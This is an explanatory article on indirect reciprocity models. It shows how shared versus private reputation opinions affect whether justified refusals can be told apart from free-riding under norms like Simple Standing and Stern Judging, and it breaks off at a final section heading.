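# Private opinions in indirect reciprocity, and whether punishment can tell free-riders from justified punishers

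## How does indirect reciprocity work, and what is a justified refusal?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that rests on reputation. One person helps another and is later helped by a third person who knows about it. In direct reciprocity, two people who keep meeting trade favours with each other. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and argued in 1987 that moral systems grow out of it. Since the late 1990s, evolutionary game theorists have studied indirect reciprocity with small mathematical models of a population in which behaviours spread if they earn more than others and die out if they earn less.

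Cooperation of this kind lasts only if people stop helping those who never help, since otherwise people do better by taking help and never giving it. But a refusal is ambiguous. A free-rider refuses everyone to avoid giving anything up, while a cooperative person refuses free-riders, and an onlooker sees only that each declined to help someone. Tanaka's *An Intention Signaling Strategy for Indirect Reciprocity* describes telling the two apart as a difficult problem that any system of indirect reciprocity has to solve.

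When everyone agrees on each person's reputation, the problem can be solved by excusing a refusal if the person refused had a bad reputation. Most of the classical theory assumes this agreement. That is a strong assumption, but understanding this case first makes the problems caused by separate opinions much easier to see.

### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. In each round, two people from a large population are randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can help (C, for "cooperate"), which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or refuse (D, for "defect"), in which case neither gains or loses anything. If b = 3 and c = 1, each act of help creates a surplus of 2, but the donor would be better off by 1 in that round by refusing.

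Partners change every round, so nobody can repay a favour or a slight directly. Instead, reputation links one round to the next. Each person's reputation is either good or bad, and observers update it whenever that person acts as donor, but not when they are the recipient.

An *action rule* specifies what a donor does to a recipient whom the donor considers good or bad. "Help the good, refuse the bad" and "refuse everyone" are both action rules. An *assessment rule*, written R(X, A), specifies how an observer judges a donor who took action A toward a recipient whom the observer considers X. If R(bad, D) = good, observers think well of a donor who refused a recipient they consider bad. Such a refusal is a *justified refusal* (most papers write "justified defection"). A *social norm* combines an action rule with an assessment rule, for example "help the good, refuse the bad, and think well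 of others who do the same".

Observers make mistakes. With probability μ, the *assessment error*, the name that goes on record is the opposite of the one that follows from the rule. At μ = 0.02, two in every hundred donors who help a good recipient come away with a bad name. Under *public assessment* everyone at least shares the mistake, because the whole population has one opinion of each person. (Under private assessment each observer keeps a separate list of opinions, and the lists can differ.)

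A norm is *evolutionarily stable* if a rare deviant earns strictly less than the people who follow it. Under public assessment, a lone dissenter cannot change how the community judges, so only deviant action rules need to be checked, as Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) point out in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. A stable norm does not necessarily produce cooperation. Universal refusal is stable because a good reputation brings no help when everybody refuses, so anyone who helps loses c and gets nothing in return. The aim is therefore to find norms that are stable and also keep people helping.

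### Why Image Scoring fails

The simplest assessment rule, Image Scoring, depends only on the deed, so anyone who helps is good and anyone who refuses is bad. It goes back to Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. They gave each of 100 simulated players a score that rose by one with every act of help and fell by one with every refusal. Players differed in the lowest score at which they would help a recipient. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and only two or three interactions per player in a lifetime, players who helped anyone with a score of zero or more had taken over by generation 166. For a simpler version with two scores, Nowak and Sigmund proved that such discriminating players can hold out against defectors only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's score.

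That proof considers only discriminators and defectors. When the simulation also allowed random mutations, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Players who helped everybody drifted in among the discriminators, defectors then exploited them, and eventually discriminators drove the defectors out again. Nowak and Sigmund also noted a weakness in the rule itself, which is that discriminators lower their own score when they refuse to help a low scorer.

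Suppose Bob has a bad name because he refused to help a neighbour with a good name. Ann, as donor, then refuses to help Bob, as the action rule requires. Under Image Scoring, her refusal gives her a bad name too. Carla refuses Ann for the same reason and also gets a bad name. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, describe the bad image as contagious and call the result the "Scoring dilemma". One wrong entry against Bob would start the same chain even if he were not a free-rider.

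How bad is the incentive, exactly? It depends on what a good name is worth. Suppose everybody helps the good and refuses the bad. A name lasts until its owner next acts as donor, and since each round makes a player donor or recipient with equal probability, on average one turn as recipient falls in between. A good name therefore brings one extra benefit, b, which is the value Glynatsi and colleagues derive. Helping raises the probability of a good name from μ to 1 − μ. So the donor gains (1 − 2μ)b in reputation, pays c, and finds helping worthwhile when

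(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, a donor who helps gives up 1 and gains 2.88. Under Image Scoring, these amounts are the same whoever the recipient is. If helping a good recipient benefits the donor, helping a bad one does so equally, and a donor who refuses a bad recipient loses 1.88. If helping does not benefit the donor, the donor should refuse everyone. No values of b and c make "help the good, refuse the bad" strictly the best thing to do.

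Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, also concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur. Leimar and Hammerstein had raised similar doubts in 2001, according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. A population that mixes discriminators with unconditional helpers can do better for a while. Unconditional helpers also help people with bad reputations, which makes a good reputation less valuable, so at some point they stop spreading and coexist with the discriminators. But random shocks eventually drive such a population to universal refusal, according to Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*.

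The one way to rescue a rule that ignores the recipient is for observers to forgive refusals at random. This is delicate, because the probability of forgiving must be exactly the one that makes helping and refusing equally profitable. In the running example, observers would have to forgive about 65% of refusals. Every action rule then earns the same, so free-riders do no better or worse than anyone else, and nothing pushes them out.

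### Looking at the person refused

The more robust fix is to consider whom the donor refused. Robert Sugden proposed this in 1986, before anyone had simulated image scores. In his proposal, a donor can refuse to help and stay in good standing if the recipient is in bad standing. Two assessment rules apply this idea.

| What the donor does | Image Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
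| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Simple Standing differs from Image Scoring only in the bottom cell. Stern Judging makes the same change and also treats helping someone with a bad name as an offence. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this norm emerged in a model with selection at more than one level, and they credit its success to its lack of ambiguity. Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, Ann keeps her good name after refusing Bob, so Carla helps her.

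If the recipient is bad, a donor under Simple Standing has the same reputation whether they help or refuse, so helping only loses them c. Under Stern Judging, a donor who helps a bad recipient loses both c and their good reputation, a total of 1 + 2.88 = 3.88 in the example. The calculation for a good recipient is unchanged. Both norms are therefore stable whenever b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ), which at μ = 0.02 means that the benefit must exceed the cost by a little over 4%.

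Glynatsi and colleagues also consider intended help that fails and refusals that observers mistake for help. Each kind of mistake divides the threshold by one minus its error rate. Even with all the error rates at 0.1, the benefit need only be about 1.54 times the cost, so these norms can tolerate fairly frequent mistakes under public assessment.

The repair requires more information. An Image Scorer needs to see only what the donor did. Anyone using a standing rule must also know the recipient's reputation at the time, which Panchanathan and Boyd describe as needing information about intent. When assessment is public, everyone already knows that reputation because they share one opinion of the recipient.

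### The public-assessment benchmark

Let h be the share of the population with a good name. If everyone follows the norm, a donor meets a good recipient with probability h and helps, or meets a bad one with probability 1 − h and refuses. At equilibrium the share of donors who come out good must again be h:

h = h × (chance of a good name after helping the good) + (1 − h) × (chance of a good name after refusing the bad).

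Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, both chances equal 1 − μ. The right-hand side then reduces to 1 − μ, so at μ = 0.02 the population stays at h = 0.98. The shortfall from 1 comes only from the latest errors, and each error lasts only until the person it affects next acts as donor.

Under Image Scoring, a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a good name only by mistake, with probability μ. The equation becomes h = (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h), which gives h = 0.5 for any error rate above zero and below one half, although a smaller rate takes longer to get there. If everybody starts out good and μ = 0.02, the share of good names falls to about 0.75 after 17 turns as donor and to about 0.56 after 50. With no errors, a population that starts out good stays good, so the problem is easy to miss in an error-free model.

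The figure of 0.5 applies to this kind of error, which creates undeserved good reputations as well as undeserved bad ones. Sigmund instead considers intended help that sometimes fails. These failures can only turn good reputations bad, so under Image Scoring h falls to zero.

People help exactly those with good names, so h is also the rate of helping. The table below gives average earnings over one turn as donor and one as recipient, for b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02. It assumes that nearly everyone follows the norm and that a rare deviant helps everybody or nobody.

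| Assessment rule | Share of good names, h | Follower of the norm | Deviant who helps everyone | Deviant who refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Simple Standing | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 0.12 |
| Stern Judging | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.88 | 0.12 |

Free-riders do very badly under every norm considered here. Under Image Scoring, the threat to the norm comes from players who help everyone, because they earn nearly twice as much as the norm's followers. Under Simple Standing, they earn 0.02 less than followers. The difference is small because bad recipients are so rare that helping them hardly matters. Under Stern Judging, the loss from helping everyone is about four times as large. Glynatsi and colleagues find this pattern more generally. The two norms are stable under identical conditions, but deviating from Stern Judging lowers a player's payoff more,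 averaged over all possible deviations. They suggest that this may be why Stern Judging does so well in evolutionary simulations.

A free-rider earns twice as much under the standing rules as under Image Scoring (0.12 against 0.06), because whether a refusal is justified there depends on the recipient's reputation, not the refuser's motives. A free-rider who meets a recipient with a bad reputation refuses, as always, and gets a good reputation for it. Sigmund calls it odd that a bad player can become good by refusing another bad player. Where 98% of people have good reputations, the free-rider mostly meets good recipients, refuses them too, and has a good reputation only about 4% of the time.

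When free-riders are the majority, they keep refusing one another, earn good reputations by doing so, and then collect help from the few discriminators. Sasaki and colleagues calculate that under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, discriminators must already make up a share of at least c/[(1 − 2μ)b] to drive free-riders out, if intended help never fails. In the running example, that is about 35% of the population. Showing that an established norm is stable therefore doesn't explain how it became established. Sasaki and colleagues propose a norm called Staying, under which observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. The threshold then falls to about 1%, because free-riders no longer earn good reputations by refusing one another.

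### The leading eight

Observers could also consider the donor's existing reputation, and judge a refusal by someone with a bad reputation differently from the same refusal by someone with a good one. That gives eight situations to judge (two reputations for the donor, two for the recipient, two actions) and so 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Donors who consider both reputations have 16 possible action rules. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested all 4,096 combinations under public assessment with errors. Only eight assessment rules, each with a matching action rule, were evolutionarily stable and kept cooperation high. Theorists call these norms the "leading eight".

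The leading eight norms agree on five of the eight situations. Whatever the donor's own reputation, helping a good recipient earns a good name and refusing one earns a bad name. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, which is the justified refusal. The norms differ in the other three situations, where a good or bad donor helps a bad recipient or a bad donor refuses one. Each of these can earn either a good or a bad name, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) describes their shared character as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving.

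Image Scoring is not on the list because under it a good donor loses standing by refusing to help a bad recipient. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only norms on the list for which the donor's own past is irrelevant. That makes them the natural pair to study, and much later work concentrates on them.

In a later and much larger search, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026, *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*) evaluated 1,048,576 norms, still under public assessment, in a range of two-player dilemmas that includes the donation game as a special case. The norms that were both highly stable and highly cooperative had a property the paper calls consistency: observers think well of exactly those who act as the action rule prescribes. Of the leading eight, only Stern Judging and a norm called Consistent Standing have this property. Simple Standing, for example,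 lacks it because people who follow the norm refuse to help bad recipients yet think well of others who help them.

The older result still holds, since all of the leading eight remain stable in the donation game, but the inconsistent ones can be unstable in other games. In a stag hunt, for example, where each player does best by matching the other's choice, unconditional cooperators can invade a Simple Standing population. The 0.02 that protects Simple Standing in the table above may reflect the same weakness. Peña and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether consistency is still desirable when observers disagree.

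### Two meanings of "punishment"

The literature uses the word "punishment" for two different acts. Nowak and Sigmund write that a discriminator "punishes" low scorers by refusing them help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa use the word in the same sense, as do Pacheco and colleagues when they describe the "implacable punishment" of Stern Judging. In these models, players punish a wrongdoer only by withholding a benefit.

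In other models the donor has a third option, *costly punishment* (P), in which the donor pays a cost α to impose a loss β on the recipient. A single paper can use "punishment" for both this and refusal. Glynatsi and colleagues use "justified punishment" to mean refusal when they list the principles of the leading eight, and later add costly punishment as a separate action.

From here on, "refusal" means D, withholding help, and "punishment" means P, paying to harm. Followers of a *CD norm* help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and every norm in the tables above is of this kind. Followers of a *CP norm* help good recipients and punish bad ones. A donor who refuses keeps c, exactly as a free-rider does, whereas a donor who punishes ends up worse off by α than if he had refused.

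## How do private opinions make a justified refusal look like free-riding?

When Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks badly of him, she keeps her good reputation only if observers also think badly of him. Under public assessment they always do, because everyone shares the same opinion of Bob. When people form their own opinions, Ann can follow the norm and still look like a free-rider to anyone who thinks well of Bob.

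### The opinion matrix

Under *private assessment*, a person has as many reputations as there are observers. Theorists record these in a square table called the *image matrix*, or opinion matrix. Each row holds one observer's opinions, and each column holds everyone's opinions of one person, so Carl's opinion of Bob is in Carl's row and Bob's column. With 100 people, there are 9,900 opinions of others, compared with 100 shared reputations under public assessment.

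When Bob acts as donor, only Bob's column can change. Each observer looks up the recipient in their own row, applies the assessment rule to what Bob did, and records the result. Assessment errors still occur with probability μ, but each observer now makes them separately. Anyone who missed the act keeps their old entry. Donors also decide what to do from their own row. Public assessment is the special case in which all the entries in each column are the same.

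Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, give three reasons why opinions may differ: observers make mistakes, only some people see a given act, and people may use different assessment rules. Missed acts alone can cause disagreement. If Carl last saw Bob refuse to help a good recipient and Dora last saw him help one, they disagree about Bob although each judged correctly. In the models below, everyone uses the same rule, so opinions differ only because of mistakes and missed acts.

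### One mistake, four people

Bob has just helped someone everyone considers good, so he deserves a good reputation too. Carl records him as good, but Ann and Dora each record him as bad by mistake. Everyone still agrees about everyone else. Ann is then the donor and Bob the recipient, and she refuses to help him.

| Observer | Opinion of Bob | Opinion of Ann before the refusal | Opinion of Ann after the refusal |
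|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | good | good | bad |
| Dora | bad | good | good |

Carl thinks Bob is good, so to him Ann refused a good person, as a free-rider would. Dora thinks Bob is bad, so she excuses the refusal. Both applied the same assessment rule correctly, but because they disagree about Bob, they now disagree about Ann too.

The disagreement can spread further. Suppose Carl is the next donor and refuses to help Ann because he thinks badly of her. Dora still thinks well of Ann, so she takes Carl for a free-rider, while anyone who shares Carl's opinion of Ann excuses him. Opinion is now divided over Bob, Ann and Carl, although nobody has made a mistake since the first two about Bob.

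Takahashi and Mashima (2006), in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, described the same chain and called the mistakes behind it "subjective", meaning that one observer can make them alone. Earlier models had mostly assumed "objective" mistakes, which everybody shares. A shared mistake about Bob is unfair to him but doesn't harm Ann, because everyone who sees her refuse him agrees that he is bad. Takahashi and Mashima also noted that people who help everyone avoid this problem under Simple Standing, because they never refuse anybody and so leave observers nothing to misread.

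Suppose Carl instead meets Bob and helps him. Under Simple Standing, helping anyone earns a good name, so Dora and everybody else think well of Carl, and the disagreement over Bob spreads no further. Under Stern Judging, Dora gives Carl a bad name for helping someone she considers bad. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, give this difference as the reason opinions can recover under Simple Standing, where every act of help brings observers back into agreement about the donor, apart from fresh mistakes. Under Stern Judging, the recipient's reputation always matters, so any disagreement about the recipient carries over to the donor.

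### When opinions are independent

The frequency of such misjudgements is easiest to calculate when opinions are *independent*, so that Carl's opinion of Bob gives no clue to Dora's. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show that opinions are independent in a large population if a single, randomly chosen person observes each act, because no two people then base their opinions of Bob on the same act.

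Let h be the share of opinions that are good. The donor and the observer each independently think the recipient is good with probability h, which gives four cases.

| Donor's opinion of the recipient | Observer's opinion of the recipient | Probability | Donor's action | Verdict under Simple Standing | Verdict under Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | h² | helps | good | good |
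| good | bad | h(1 − h) | helps | good | bad |
| bad | good | h(1 − h) | refuses | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | (1 − h)² | refuses | good | good |

Ann and Carl are in the third row, Ann and Dora in the fourth. Under public assessment the two middle rows cannot occur.

Under Simple Standing only the third row leads to a bad verdict, so the verdict is good with probability 1 − h(1 − h), or 1 − h + h². Observers then record a share μ of all verdicts the wrong way round. As before, the population settles where h reproduces itself:

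h = (1 − 2μ)(1 − h + h²) + μ.

Under Stern Judging the second row leads to a bad verdict as well, which leaves only the two cases where donor and observer agree:

h = (1 − 2μ)(h² + (1 − h)²) + μ.

At μ = 0.02, the first equation gives h = 0.875 and the second gives h = 0.5, compared with 0.98 for both norms under public assessment.

Everyone in this population follows the norm, so every refusal is justified to the donor. But with probability h, the observer thinks well of the person refused, and so the refusal looks like free-riding. Under Simple Standing, this happens in seven out of eight refusals. Recording mistakes account for only about a seventh of all bad opinions. The rest come from observers who applied the rule correctly but disagreed with the donor about the person refused.

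Even rare mistakes do a good deal of damage. The solution of the first equation is

h = 1 / (1 + √(μ/(1 − μ))),

so for small μ the share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate. To bring h back up to 0.98, observers would have to make about 4 mistakes in 10,000 judgements instead of 200. Sigmund obtains nearly the same expression, 1/(1 + √ε), for a population whose only errors are intended acts of help that fail with probability ε.

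The square root appears because bad opinions create new ones almost as fast as old ones disappear. Suppose a small share x of opinions is bad. A donor then refuses with probability x, and the observer nearly always disapproves. The exception is when donor and observer both think the recipient is bad, which happens with probability x². Without mistakes, the share of bad opinions would therefore shrink by about x², but mistakes add about μ. The loss and gain balance when x² is close to μ, so x is close to √μ.

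### Why Stern Judging ends at a coin toss

Under Stern Judging, a donor with a bad opinion of someone whom most observers like refuses to help, and those observers then disapprove of the donor. When observing, the same person also disapproves of others who help that recipient. Because of these two effects, a small share x of bad opinions becomes about 2x after the next round of judgements, and then about 4x.

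Suppose everybody starts with a good opinion of everybody else, μ = 0.02, and observers update every opinion once per round. If opinions are independent, h falls to 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.77, 0.64 and 0.54 in the first six rounds and to 0.50 in the seventh. If observers make only one mistake in 10,000, the decline takes about fifteen rounds, but h still falls to 0.50. With no mistakes, h = 1 is also a solution, but it is unstable because any disagreement from another source roughly doubles each round at first.

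The result does not depend on independence. Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the donor did what the observer would have done. Two observers who agree about the recipient therefore reach the same verdict on the donor, and two who disagree reach opposite verdicts, whichever action the donor takes. Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen person, and let e = 2μ(1 − μ) be the probability that exactly one of them makes a mistake. If both are watching, the probability that they disagree about the donor afterwards is

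d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

Without mistakes this equals d, so on average the observers disagree as much as they did before. With mistakes, d drifts towards one half and stays there, however small e is. An observer sees a donor as good when the two agree about the recipient, so h also ends at one half.

The decline is slower when everyone is watching, because people who judge the same act start out with mostly matching opinions. At μ = 0.02, h is still about 0.73 after everyone has been donor ten times, and it is 0.51 after fifty turns.

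Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, proved the general result for a large population in which any given share of people observes each act. In their model, intended help sometimes fails, which gives some people bad reputations that observers can then disagree about. Once observers make mistakes or miss some acts, h = 1/2 is the only possible outcome. They also simulated 100 people, with 99% of them observing each act, a 1% error rate and all opinions good at the start. After 50 acts, the opinion matrix showed clear vertical stripes, so observers still agreed about almost everyone. By 5,000 acts, it was a random scatter of good and bad. Uchida and Sasaki attribute this to Stern Judging having no mechanism for repairing a mismatch between two observers.

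Satoshi Uchida had already found the collapse in simulations published in 2010. As Sigmund summarises them, the smallest departure from perfect information was disastrous under Stern Judging, and people did no better than if they had tossed a coin to decide whether to help. Under Simple Standing, a large majority still agreed about one another.

### Two camps

Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012), in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out what happens if disagreement passes from person to person without growing or shrinking on average, and nobody makes mistakes but people start with different opinions. Everyone in their model sees every act and judges it correctly. Each initial opinion is good with probability p, independently of the others.

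Sixteen assessment rules depend on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Under twelve of them, everyone gives the same verdict on helping, refusing or both, so agreement builds up until no differences are left. Under the other four, including Stern Judging, people divide into two camps with opposite opinions of every person. Only Stern Judging also makes each camp help its own members and refuse everyone else. A donor who follows the norm always does what the rest of the camp would have done, so members come to think well of one another.

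The camps have sizes p and 1 − p, where p is the share of initial opinions that are good. If p is 80%, the population splits 80 to 20, and about 68% of opinions are good in the long run (0.8² + 0.2²). Nobody assigned people to camps beforehand, and the members of a camp have only their initial opinions in common.

Free-riders benefit when opinion is split between a larger and a smaller camp. A free-rider who refuses to help a member of the larger camp gets a bad reputation in that camp, but the smaller camp considers the refusal justified and will help the free-rider. Disagreement therefore lets free-riding look like justified refusal, as well as making justified refusal look like free-riding.

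These camps depend on the absence of mistakes. The formula for d also applies to two members of the same camp, so if occasional mistakes keep happening, those two also end up disagreeing half the time. A follow-up, *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2016), found that a related rule called Judging produces many exclusive groups instead of two, again with perfect information and no errors. That grouping is unstable when people miss some acts or fail to act as they intended.

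### When many people watch the same act

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki modeled reputations in a large population where everyone sees every act, judges it separately, and follows the same norm. They defined a person's goodness as the share of the population that thinks well of that person, and calculated how many people have each level of goodness.

Under Stern Judging, everyone has a goodness of about one half, whatever the error rate. Under Image Scoring, the average is also one half, but nearly all observers (a share 1 − μ) consider half the people good, and almost none (a share μ) consider the other half good. An average reputation of 0.5 can therefore occur when observers agree about almost everybody, as under Image Scoring, or when they agree only by chance, as under Stern Judging.

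The *opinion correlation*, r, distinguishes these cases. It is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Two independent opinions differ with probability 2h(1 − h), which is 0.5 when h = 0.5. Under Image Scoring with μ = 0.02, two observers disagree only about 4% of the time, so r is about 0.92. Under Stern Judging, r is 0.

Simple Standing has the most intricate pattern. Anyone who helps gets a goodness of 1 − μ, regardless of whom they helped. At μ = 0.02, this top class contains 96% of the population. Suppose Ann is among the 2% who wrongly think badly of Bob, and she refuses him. The other 98% see her refuse a good person, and her goodness drops to about 0.04. Most donors who then meet Ann refuse her, and because nearly everyone thinks badly of her, those donors have a goodness of 0.94. A donor who is in the minority that thinks badly of one of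 those donors, and refuses them, drops to 0.08, and the pattern continues through an endless series of ever smaller classes. About 1.9% of people are in Ann's position at any time, and they recover as soon as they help somebody.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out the paradox that some people are much worse off under Simple Standing than under Stern Judging, even though observers under Simple Standing approve in all the same cases and one more. This happens because a refusal seriously damages someone's reputation only where most people have very good reputations.

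Averaged over all these classes, h is about 0.96 under Simple Standing, in line with the approximation 1 − 2μ that Murase and Hilbe derive for small error rates. The opinion correlation is about 0.46. Shared observation also makes justified refusals easier to recognise. About 52% of refusals look unjustified to a given observer, compared with 87.5% when opinions are independent.

The table below shows the share of observers who think well of each of three kinds of people when μ = 0.02 and nearly everyone follows the norm.

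| Who judges each act | Simple Standing: follower | Simple Standing: helps everyone | Simple Standing: refuses everyone | Stern Judging: follower | Stern Judging: refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one opinion | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Everyone watches and judges privately | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One random observer per act | 0.875 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

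When opinions are private, observers using Stern Judging cannot tell followers from free-riders at all. Observers using Simple Standing can still tell them apart quite well, even in the bottom row, but followers now have worse reputations than people who help everyone. This matters for evolutionary stability because it gives unconditional helpers a chance to spread.

### An early result in favour of Stern Judging

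The first systematic comparison under private mistakes ranked the two norms in the opposite order, with Stern Judging above Simple Standing. Takahashi and Mashima simulated 300 players over 10,000 generations, with both kinds of error (doing the wrong thing and misperceiving what someone did) at 2.5%. They tested fourteen assessment rules, starting each time with a population that used only that rule, and let players who helped everyone or no one arise by mutation. Simple Standing sometimes failed to keep players helping. The only two rules that reliably succeeded were Stern Judging, which they call "extra standing", and a harsher rule under which only help to a good recipient earns a good name.

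Takahashi and Mashima give the explanation visible in the table, that followers of Simple Standing lose reputation by refusing people whom others like, while unconditional helpers do not. In a second analysis, with 1,000 players over 50 rounds, they let a 1% minority try to invade. Unconditional helpers did better against Simple Standing the more often observers misperceived things separately, but could not invade either of the two harsher rules. Takahashi and Mashima concluded that "the friend of my enemy is my enemy," meaning that people must think badly of those who help the bad.

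The players' short lives explain how this can be consistent with Uchida and Sasaki's proof. Takahashi and Mashima gave everyone a good reputation at the start of each generation. In the 300-player simulation, a generation lasted 1,500 rounds with one donor per round, so each player was donor only about five times. By the formula for d, roughly 80% of opinions under Stern Judging would still be good at that point. Takahashi and Mashima noticed that the share of good reputations kept falling when observers made perception errors independently, but they considered the decline minimal, whereas the proof concerns where the decline ends. Stern Judging may therefore work well enough in a group whose reputations are often reset, but it fails in a long-lived one.

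### How many observers does agreement need?

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that under public assessment, neither the level of cooperation nor the conditions for stability change if the community learns of each act only with probability q. A donor's acts then affect their reputation only a fraction q as often, but each reputation lasts 1/q times as long, so there is more to gain or lose each time, and the two effects cancel exactly.

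They no longer cancel when opinions are private, because people who missed an act still judge the donor by an earlier one. Most mathematical work had dealt only with the extremes, where either everybody observes each act or hardly anybody does. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, studied the cases in between. They simulated populations of 100 people under 171 strategies and a range of error rates, with each bystander observing an act with probability 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, or with only one observer per act. In each case they compared the rate of agreement between people with the rate expected by chance.

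When everyone observed, agreement was at least five percentage points above chance in about a quarter of the cases with conditional strategies (help some, refuse others). Agreement declined steadily as people observed less, and with a single observer it was practically at chance. This supports the independence assumption in models with a single observer, for which it was made, but it also means that results from those models may not carry over to groups where many people see the same thing.

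Strategies that always help or always refuse produced almost no extra agreement at any observation rate. Krellner and Han explain that observers can agree beyond chance only if some people have better reputations than others. There are no such differences when everyone treats everyone the same way. Among followers of a conditional norm, they arise by luck. Someone who happens to meet a recipient she likes will help and impress everyone watching, while someone who meets a recipient he dislikes will refuse and lose his good reputation with most observers.

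Under some norms, however, people who see the same acts can still disagree about reputations. In these simulations too, agreement under Stern Judging fell to the chance level even though everyone was watching. The effect of more agreement on reputations also depends on the norm. More agreement raises the share of good opinions under Simple Standing and leaves it unchanged under Image Scoring, and Krellner and Han found one norm under which more agreement lowers that share.

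Everyone in each of Krellner and Han's simulated populations followed the same norm, so the simulations do not show which norms would resist invaders. Observers also did not talk to one another, and Krellner and Han expect more agreement where people pass on their judgements. They add that agreement increases inequality in the short run. With one observer per act, Ann can lose one person's good opinion by refusing Bob. If everybody is watching and follows Simple Standing, she loses the good opinion of nearly everyone until she next helps somebody.

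## Can cooperation be evolutionarily stable when opinions differ?

A norm lasts only if its followers earn more than people who ignore it. Under private assessment, followers can have worse reputations than people who help everyone, but they save the cost c each time they refuse to help. The table shows the net effect under Simple Standing, for c = 1 and μ = 0.02. As before, earnings cover one turn as donor and one as recipient, in a population where nearly everyone follows the norm.

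| Who judges each act | Benefit b | Follower | Helps everyone | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one opinion | 3 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 0.12 |
| Everyone shares one opinion | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Everyone watches and judges privately | 3 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.17 |
| Everyone watches and judges privately | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| One random observer per act | 3 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
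| One random observer per act | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Free-riders do badly in every row. Unconditional helpers are the danger, because they make it easier for free-riders to spread. If everyone watches, followers do better than unconditional helpers at b = 1.5 but worse at b = 3. With a single observer, followers do worse at both values.

Under Stern Judging, followers and free-riders have equally good names, so at b = 3 a free-rider earns 1.50 and a follower only 1.00.

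### Why independent opinions remove the reason to discriminate

Suppose Ann must decide whether to help Bob while Carl watches. Carl will judge her choice by his own opinion of Bob. Ann's opinion of Bob therefore matters to her reputation only if it helps her predict Carl's, which it cannot do when opinions are independent.

With one random observer and μ = 0.02, Carl thinks well of Bob with probability 0.875, whether or not Ann does. If he thinks well of Bob, helping raises Ann's chance of a good reputation by 0.96. If he thinks badly of Bob, Simple Standing gives her a good reputation whether or not she helps. So on average, helping raises her chance of a good reputation by 0.84, which is worth 0.84b. At b = 3 this is 2.52, above the cost of 1, so Ann should help Bob even if she is convinced he is a free-rider. If b is below 1.19, the cost exceeds the expected benefit, and she should refuse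 to help even people she thinks well of.

Murase and Hilbe prove that this holds for every norm of this type. Let p be the share of recipients whom a deviant helps. When opinions are independent, the deviant's earnings are

(bP − c) × p + a constant,

where P is the increase in the chance of being helped later that one act of help brings. For norms that help the good and refuse the bad,

P = h × [R(good, C) − R(good, D)] + (1 − h) × [R(bad, C) − R(bad, D)].

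Here R(X, A) is the probability of a good verdict, taking mistakes into account. Earnings are linear in p, so they peak at p = 1 or p = 0. The best policy is to help everyone if bP is greater than c and nobody if bP is less than c. If the two are equal, every policy earns the same, as with the randomly forgiving version of Image Scoring. Under Stern Judging, h is one half, so the two terms cancel and P is zero, which makes free-riding the best policy however large the benefit.

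A person could ignore reputations and help a random 87.5% of recipients. An observer would judge this person's refusals unjustified 87.5% of the time, the same rate as for a conscientious follower of Simple Standing. The two have the same reputation and earnings, so random helpers can drift into the population. Murase and Hilbe confirmed this in simulations of 100 people, and found that the two remain tied as random helpers become more common.

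More detailed reputations don't help, because the donor still has no information about the observer's opinion of the recipient. The proof also covers reputations with three or more grades, and Murase and Hilbe argue that it extends to numerical scores and to norms that consider the donor's own record.

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) reached a similar result earlier in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity with private assessment*. They looked for stable strategies among all the moral rules their model allowed, and found many when nobody made mistakes but none once mistakes occurred.

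### How much agreement is enough?

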